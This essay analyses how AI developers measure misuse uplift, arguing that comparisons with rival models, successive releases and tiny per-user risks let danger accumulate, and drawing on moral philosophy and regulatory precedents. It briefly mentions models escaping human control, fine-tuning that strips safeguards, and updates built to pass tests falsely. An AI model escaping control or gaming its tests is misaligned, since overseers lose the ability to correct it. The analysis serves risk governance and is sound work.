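A developer that correctly assesses a rival's model can still add to harm by matching its weaker safeguards, because some attackers may not know about that model or be able to switch to it easily. They may have heard only of the most famous chatbot, or the alternative may need expensive hardware or technical skill to run. Suppose that 60% of attackers would use only the famous model, whose filters limit them to a 0.2% chance of success, while the other 40% get a 0.56% chance from an obscure unfiltered model. If the famous model's developer removes its filters because the obscure one has none, every attacker gets a 0.56% chance.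 On the usual assumptions, this adds 1,080 expected deaths a year.

Transparency can make this worse. If a company announces that it is relaxing its safeguards because a particular rival has none, it tells attackers whose model to use. The company could instead give the details to a regulator and tell the public only that it has relaxed its safeguards.

The argument also requires that attackers gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely because different models can have different strengths.

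The argument that a model adds little risk because a competitor's model is just as dangerous is even weaker for risks other than misuse. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful health advice, a second chatbot with the same flaw exposes more people to such advice. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

Some other industries compare new risks with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art. That comparison sets a minimum standard based on a system that society already accepts. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biological research offers a closer parallel, because one more laboratory working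 with a virus that many others already study may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so somebody has already examined the risk they pose.

### How standards could fall

If every company may relax its safeguards to nearly the level of the least careful one, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Suppose five companies have filters that stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases an equally capable model with almost no filter. The other five could each relax their filters within weeks and cite the sixth company's model as their excuse. Even if the sixth company had planned to add a filter later, it would then have little reason to do so.

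Standards could also fall gradually, through a series of changes that each seem too small to matter. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum warned in June 2025 that such comparisons could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that shared industry practices might help. The warning carries some weight because the Forum is the AI companies' own industry body. How quickly small increases in risk could add up depends on their size and on how often companies reset the baseline.

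Under the recommendations by Raman and colleagues at Berkeley, even a small detected uplift could trigger a closer look. This could catch a gradual increase if evaluators measure uplift from a fixed date. It wouldn't help a company that compares its model with an equally capable rival, because the comparison would show no uplift.

There is good evidence that companies copy each other's policies. Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after it published the first one. They worry that some companies may now treat version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in return.

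### Which objections the new rules answer

Anthropic's promise to keep its weapons safeguards whatever competitors do is the best protection against a sudden collapse in standards. If a rival removed its filters, the current policy would give Anthropic no grounds for removing its own. But Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company has withdrawn one promise that many people thought was firm. The promised safeguards are also weaker than those Anthropic recommends that the industry use against well-resourced attackers.

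The duty to acknowledge absolute risk partly addresses the worry about gradual decline. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so readers can see whether the overall rating is rising even if each release adds little. But the policy sets no maximum for total risk. Anthropic could report that the risk was unacceptably high and still go ahead. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm people as much as a pause would.

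The rules do less to address the difficulty of judging competitors. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish what it knows, which lets a rival correct a mistake, but doesn't set any particular standard of proof. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitors are being careful. OpenAI's policy is stricter as written, because it requires rigorous confirmation.

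Neither company's policy requires it to show that attackers know about the competitor's model and can easily switch to it. The foreign availability criteria in American export law would fill much of this gap.

Approval by the trust involves people who don't profit from the release, but they may depend on Anthropic's staff for the facts. Outside review is required only when a report covers extremely capable models and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review, and it would be sensible to do so whenever Anthropic relies on a comparison with competitors.

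Companies could also report two uplift figures, one measured against what attackers had on a fixed date and one against the best model they can currently get. For the invented model at the start, the figures would be 1,800 added deaths compared with 2021 and none compared with the best current model. Readers would then see that withholding this one model would save nobody, and that attackers now have far more help than they did in 2021. The second figure would require testing a competitor's model directly, which is feasible, since OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025.

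## How to add up small contributions

Reporting uplift against two baselines wouldn't settle what to do about many contributions that are each small. Uplift can build up in four ways:

- over successive models, when each release helps attackers slightly more than the last
- over rival models, when an attacker combines several or tries each one until it answers
- over the steps of one plan, when a model helps a little with every step
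- over many users, when a model gives each of millions of people a tiny chance of causing harm

A rule that catches one of these can easily miss the others.

### From one model to the next

In Anthropic's planning trial, people using Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 scored 1.53, 1.70 and 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. Sonnet 4 raised scores only 1.11-fold over Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4 only 1.49-fold over Sonnet 4. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because 2.53 was close to its cutoff of 2.8, which a comparison with Sonnet 4 alone would not have shown.

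Steps of this size compound quickly. Suppose, using the usual invented figures, that an attacker makes five attempts a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and that each success kills 100,000 people. If five releases in a row each multiply the chance of success by 1.5, it rises to about 1.5%, and expected deaths rise from 1,000 to about 7,600 a year.

| Release | Chance of success | Uplift over the last release | Uplift over no AI | Deaths a year added by this release | Total added deaths a year |
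|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Second | 0.45% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 750 | 1,250 |
| Third | 0.68% | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1,125 | 2,375 |
| Fourth | 1.01% | 1.5 | 5.1 | 1,688 | 4,063 |
| Fifth | 1.52% | 1.5 | 7.6 | 2,531 | 6,594 |

No model exceeds a 2.8-fold cutoff if the company compares each one with its predecessor, but the third does if the comparison is with having no AI. The fifth model adds five times as many deaths as the first, even though both increase deaths by the same ratio over what came before.

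Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially, as it does in the table. They worry most about a developer that justifies each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one, because the developer can't withdraw any of these releases. Ziosi and colleagues compare the danger to that of a frog that doesn't notice its water coming to a boil.

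A developer can avoid this by measuring every model from the same starting point, and it can keep that record itself. It needs a test that can measure the total uplift across releases. Anthropic's planning trial can't show more than 4-fold uplift, so it couldn't measure the total for this series from the fourth release onward.

### Across the steps of a plan

Suppose an attack has eight independent steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one. The whole attack then succeeds 0.39% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 59%, the whole attack succeeds 1.47% of the time, nearly four times as often. On the usual assumptions, this increase adds about 5,400 expected deaths a year. But none of these changes would count as material under the ten-percentage-point cutoff that Gupta and colleagues apply to both single steps and the whole attack, because the chance of completing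 each step rises by nine points and the chance of completing the whole attack by about one.

The fourfold figure assumes that the steps are independent, but they probably aren't, because someone who is good at one step is likely to be good at the next. In the extreme case, anyone who can complete one step can complete all eight, and the chance of completing the whole attack rises from 50% to 59%, an uplift of only 1.18-fold. Average scores for each step can't show which case is closer to the truth. Evaluators would have to check whether the same people succeed at every step, which they can do with data they already have.

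### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

A developer might accept this arithmetic and still ask why it should make an effort to avoid a contribution that makes no noticeable difference. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) discusses such cases in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. He argues that it is a mistake to ignore an effect because it is improbable, tiny or shared with others.

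One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of a joint result. Four people are enough to work a lift and save 100 trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, his equal share would be 20 lives, but he has saved nobody and could have saved ten other people elsewhere. Similarly, dividing 1,800 added deaths among ten AI developers gives 180 each, but that figure does not measure how many people would live if one developer withdrew its model.

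Parfit imagines an engineer who ignores any risk of one in a million. Suppose each part of a nuclear reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any day. With 100 reactors of 1,000 parts each, the chance of a catastrophe within ten days is 63%. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot with many users. If it answers 100 million science questions a day, and each answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving an attacker a missing step, it will give attackers a missing step about 36 times a year.

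Effects can also be too small for anyone to notice. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain imperceptibly, and together they cause agony. It would be absurd to conclude that none of them does anything wrong.

Rival AI models raise the problem of redundant acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference. Parfit holds that both acted wrongly because they killed him together. To keep bystanders out of the group, he counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If ten interchangeable chatbots would each supply an attacker's missing step, the group includes all ten developers. It excludes a company whose model only corrected the attacker's spelling.

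Parfit later changed his mind about this part of the argument. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) writes that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. He writes that people should instead do whatever has the best expected results, given what they have reason to believe about everyone else. He adds that one could still say that people have together acted wrongly, even if each does their best given what the others do.

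On this later view, a developer may do nothing wrong by removing its filter if it knows the filter is futile because attackers can all use an equally good unfiltered model. The developers as a group could still have produced a better outcome, which is a good reason to have a regulator that can decide for all of them at once.

### Triggers and buffers

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also defends judging each act by its expected effect. Unlike copyright judges, he doesn't need to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th triggers an order for 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know the butcher's sales count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed.

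The same reasoning applies to uplift. If a thousand small pieces of help lead on average to one attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll of each is 100 deaths, even if 999 of them make no difference.

But the expected effect of one act can differ from the average effect of all such acts. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 the following month only if sales pass 18,000. Buying one shirt could in principle lead him to print 5,000 more, but sales never get close to 18,000, so the chance is far below 1 in 5,000 and the expected effect is almost zero.

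Budolfson's objection is the best philosophical support for calling some uplift negligible. If every group that wants a certain weapon lacks a material it has no prospect of getting, better advice may change nothing. But a developer would need evidence of this buffer, like the years of sales figures that the T-shirt buyer has. Developers seldom have such evidence for all attackers, some of whom may be close to success.

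Contributions that have no visible effect individually can together make a plan succeed. Suppose a plan has five fatal flaws and each of five successive models fixes one more. In a trial that counts only successful plans, the first four models would show no uplift and the fifth would appear responsible for the whole effect. Each of the first four developers could truthfully say that its model made no difference to the plan's success when it was released.

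The philosopher Julia Nefsky has a different objection. According to Chappell's blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she is sceptical of using expected value both when an act has a tiny chance of a large effect and when it can have only a tiny effect. Kagan holds that even gradual harms must have a trigger somewhere. Nefsky replied that he was too quick to dismiss cases where pain grows so gradually that no single act makes it worse. Nye argues that the expected-value approach works even if there is no precise fact about when an outcome becomes harmful. For weapons, this dispute matters less than Budolfson's objection, because death isn't a matter of degree.

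Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference by itself, so a small contribution isn't necessarily pointless. She is less sympathetic to the idea of contributing merely to take part. If the aim is only to show solidarity, holding up a banner would do just as well. A filter that can't stop or delay any attacker is open to the same criticism, even if installing it looks responsible.

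### Splitting a risk until each part is negligible

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) objects to any cutoff below which risks are ignored. Its main argument is a dilemma about where to apply the cutoff. If officials apply it to each town separately, a risk can fall below it everywhere and still be almost certain to kill somebody in the country. If they apply it to the whole population over time, they have to predict every other risk that people will face, including those from chemicals nobody has introduced yet, which no real regulator can do.

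AI developers could split a risk by time instead of by town. Suppose a rule ignores any release that adds fewer than 100 expected deaths a year. A single release with 1.5-fold uplift adds 500 and breaks the rule. If the developer spreads the same improvement over ten updates, each raises the chance of success by about 4% and adds between 41 and 60 deaths. Every update passes, though together they still add 500 deaths. The developer may not be trying to cheat, since frequent small updates are a normal way to release software.

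Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring a small risk completely. Suppose a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the cutoff, the rule treats the paints as equally good, although the committee should obviously choose the safer one. By the same reasoning, a developer should use a safeguard that has no drawbacks even on a model below the threshold.

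This argument is against ignoring risks. It is compatible with accepting them, as when a patient accepts a high risk of side effects because a medicine is worth it.

Aven and Seif defend the de minimis principle as "meaningful and useful" in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to rescue the principle by asking how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how probable it is. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) offer three arguments against this version in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*. Abnormality would also be a poor guide for uplift, because an attack that kills 100,000 people would be extremely abnormal, and safeguards are meant to prevent exactly that kind of attack.

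The dilemma is a strong argument against a cutoff used alone, but a weaker one against a cutoff combined with a rough running total. Several areas of law have used such totals without trying to predict everything.

### Dumped imports and rival models

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a country can impose extra duties on goods that foreign companies "dump", usually by selling them abroad for less than at home. As a WTO summary explains, the authorities must end an investigation if a country supplies less than 3% of the imports of that product. They can continue if several such countries together supply 7% or more. (The agreement itself says "more than 7%".)

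Suppose that two countries each supply 2.9% of another country's imported steel pipes, for a total of 5.8%. The authorities have to drop both cases. If a third country also supplies 2.9%, the total is 8.7%, and all three lose the exemption even though none of them has changed its own exports. The outcome depends on their combined share, as it does under the American rule on companies owned by several sanctioned people.

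The 7% limit also caps the total that the 3% rule can miss, while the 1% screen for ozone has no such cap. But governments rarely use the 7% clause to include small suppliers, and one proposal in WTO negotiations would have deleted it.

This kind of rule is a natural model for rival AI systems. In dumping cases, the importing country's authorities tally dumped imports using customs records. For AI, a government agency would have to collect reports from every developer, because each developer knows only its own figures.

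Deciding what to count is harder. If a company with only 1% of chatbot users has the weakest filters, most attackers may choose it, so its share of users could understate its contribution to harm. A better measure would be its share of the dangerous answers that got past companies' filters, estimated by checking a sample of conversations, though this would count a vague answer the same as a decisive one.

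### Radiation doses and many users

Radiation safety once had a rule for tiny doses spread over many people. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1996 standards let regulators exempt a use of radioactive material, such as in smoke detectors, if it met two conditions. First, nobody should receive more than about 10 microsieverts a year from it, which is less than 1% of a typical person's annual dose from natural sources. Second, the total dose to everyone from a year of the activity should be no more than about one person-sievert, which is the total if 100,000 people each receive 10 microsieverts. The second condition didn't apply if the regulator could show that exemption was the best option.

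The individual limit already allowed for some accumulation. Experts regarded a few tens of microsieverts a year as trivial, but set the limit at 10 for each exempt use because one person might be exposed to several. European proposals for a mixture factor would divide the safe dose of each chemical by that factor for the same reason.

The collective limit covered small doses spread across many people. On the common assumption that radiation carries a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, a dose of 10 microsieverts carries a risk of one in two million. If 300 million people received that dose every year, the expected toll would be 150 deaths a year. Each person's dose would be within the individual limit, but the total would be 3,000 times the collective limit.

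The agency's 2014 standards kept the individual limit and dropped the collective one, probably because of a 2007 warning from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice the agency generally follows. The commission said it was unreasonable to predict cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses over large populations. Nobody has been able to measure the effect of such small doses, so the true number of deaths might be 150 or close to zero.

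Estimates of deaths from uplift are at least as uncertain, so the commission's warning applies to them too and is a good reason not to quote a single death toll. But an evaluator who can't tell whether the total is 150 or zero hasn't shown that it is zero. A limit on the total at least makes someone check when the number of users becomes very large.

The developer would have to keep this ledger, since it knows how many people use its model and can sample their conversations. An outside auditor should check the figures. Nobody can keep such a ledger for published weights, because people can run them on their own computers without telling anyone.

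### State aid and successive releases

European Union law restricts government subsidies that could distort competition but exempts small ones. Since 2024, a company has been able to receive up to €300,000 of this exempt aid from each member state over any three-year period. Companies under common control count as one, so an owner can't multiply the limit by setting up subsidiaries.

Suppose a company receives €120,000 in January 2025 and another €120,000 in January 2026. If it applies for €80,000 in June 2027, the total would be €320,000, which is over the €300,000 limit, and the whole new grant would fall outside the exemption. By February 2028 the first grant is more than three years old and no longer counts, so the company can receive the €80,000. The rule has a loophole because the limit applies to each country separately. In principle, a company active in all 27 member states could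 collect €8.1 million.

Governments used to rely largely on companies to declare the grants they had already received. Since January 2026, each member state has had to record new grants in a central public register. An AI regulator could similarly keep a register of every release and its measured uplift, which would expose any company that spreads a 1.5-fold improvement over ten updates.

The three-year window would be a mistake for AI. Suppose a rule allows up to 4-fold uplift in any three years, and a developer's models improve 1.5-fold each year. Every three-year total is about 3.4-fold, so the developer never breaks the rule, but after nine years uplift has reached 38-fold. A company eventually spends an old subsidy, whereas attackers can go on using an old open-weight model, and newer models usually keep its abilities. The register should therefore count uplift from a fixed date.

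### Risk budgets for AI

A risk budget sets a limit on total risk in advance and divides it among the sources of risk, much as the hazard index limits combined exposure to chemicals. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a risk budget for a single AI system in use. It defines risk as expected harm and divides the budget among the system's data, hardware and models. The software monitors the system, estimates which component is adding risk and restricts it. The paper acknowledges that the division is only an accounting device, because the components affect one another.

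A budget like this might catch a system that gradually becomes less reliable. It is less suited to catastrophic misuse, because the software learns from what it observes, and a system could run for years without anyone using it in an attack. It also covers only one system, so it can't limit the combined contribution of several companies' models.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies a budget to mistaken approvals instead of harm. It concerns AI systems that analyse studies and keep receiving updates. Before testing an update, the developer assigns it a share of a fixed total chance of mistaken approval. The update uses up that share whether or not it passes. The chance of ever approving an update whose error rate is too high then stays within the total, even if someone deliberately designs updates to pass the test when they shouldn't.

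Uplift trials have the same problem. Suppose a company tests 20 dangerous models, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model. The chance of clearing at least one is 64%. To hold the overall chance to 5%, the company could allow each test only a 0.25% chance of error. Each trial would then need roughly twice as many participants to keep the same chance of clearing a harmless model. The added expense is another reason to run a few large trials instead of a small one for each release.

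A budget shared by several companies also needs a common unit, which could be the expected harm that Anterola and colleagues calculate. For each kind of misuse, they choose representative scenarios and use benchmark scores to estimate how much a model changes the risk in each. Companies could record these estimates in a shared ledger, but simply adding them up would give the wrong total wherever models overlap or work in combination.

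Researchers could measure the total directly instead of adding up contributions. The Active Site trial gave its assisted group several leading models at once, so its result reflects how they overlap and combine. Its main outcome was success on a sequence of tasks, so it also captures small gains on each one. Repeating such a trial twice a year, always using the tools available on a fixed date as the comparison, would produce a running total for the industry. These trials would not measure growth in the number of attackers, and they would have to be much larger than Active Site's to detect modest uplift. A government institute is the most plausible organisation to run them, since no single company has much reason to pay for a figure that describes all its competitors.

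### When to test again

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a rule that counted accumulated change. It required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. One way to meet this test was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with training efficiency. Two releases that each doubled effective compute would together have triggered the assessment. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to companies' safety policies, traces how risk reports every three to six months replaced this trigger. In its announcement, Anthropic described the new schedule but didn't mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger.

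A schedule is harder to evade, because the company can't avoid a report by arguing that its model has barely changed. But a lot can change in six months. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), workshop participants couldn't agree on how often to update estimates of AI risk, but they generally agreed that a fixed schedule isn't enough and that important new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly calls for new tests after any material change.

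These triggers can miss gradual change if companies compare each release only with the one before it. Suppose a company retests when a model's score on a biology exam rises by ten points, and each release gains three. No release would ever trigger a retest. If the company instead compares each release with the last model that had a full assessment, the fourth release after that model is up 12 points and triggers a new assessment.

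The size of a change is also a poor guide when the change affects safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards, so developers could remove them and still stay below a threshold based on the cost of modifications. Any change that weakens safeguards, however small, should trigger a new test.

An estimate of a model's uplift can become outdated because of changes in the world, even if the model stays the same. The workshop's participants wanted developers to record the assumptions behind each estimate and the evidence for them. A company that calls its model's uplift negligible because attackers can't obtain a certain material would list that as an assumption. If the material became easier to get, the company would have to reassess the model even if it hadn't released anything new.
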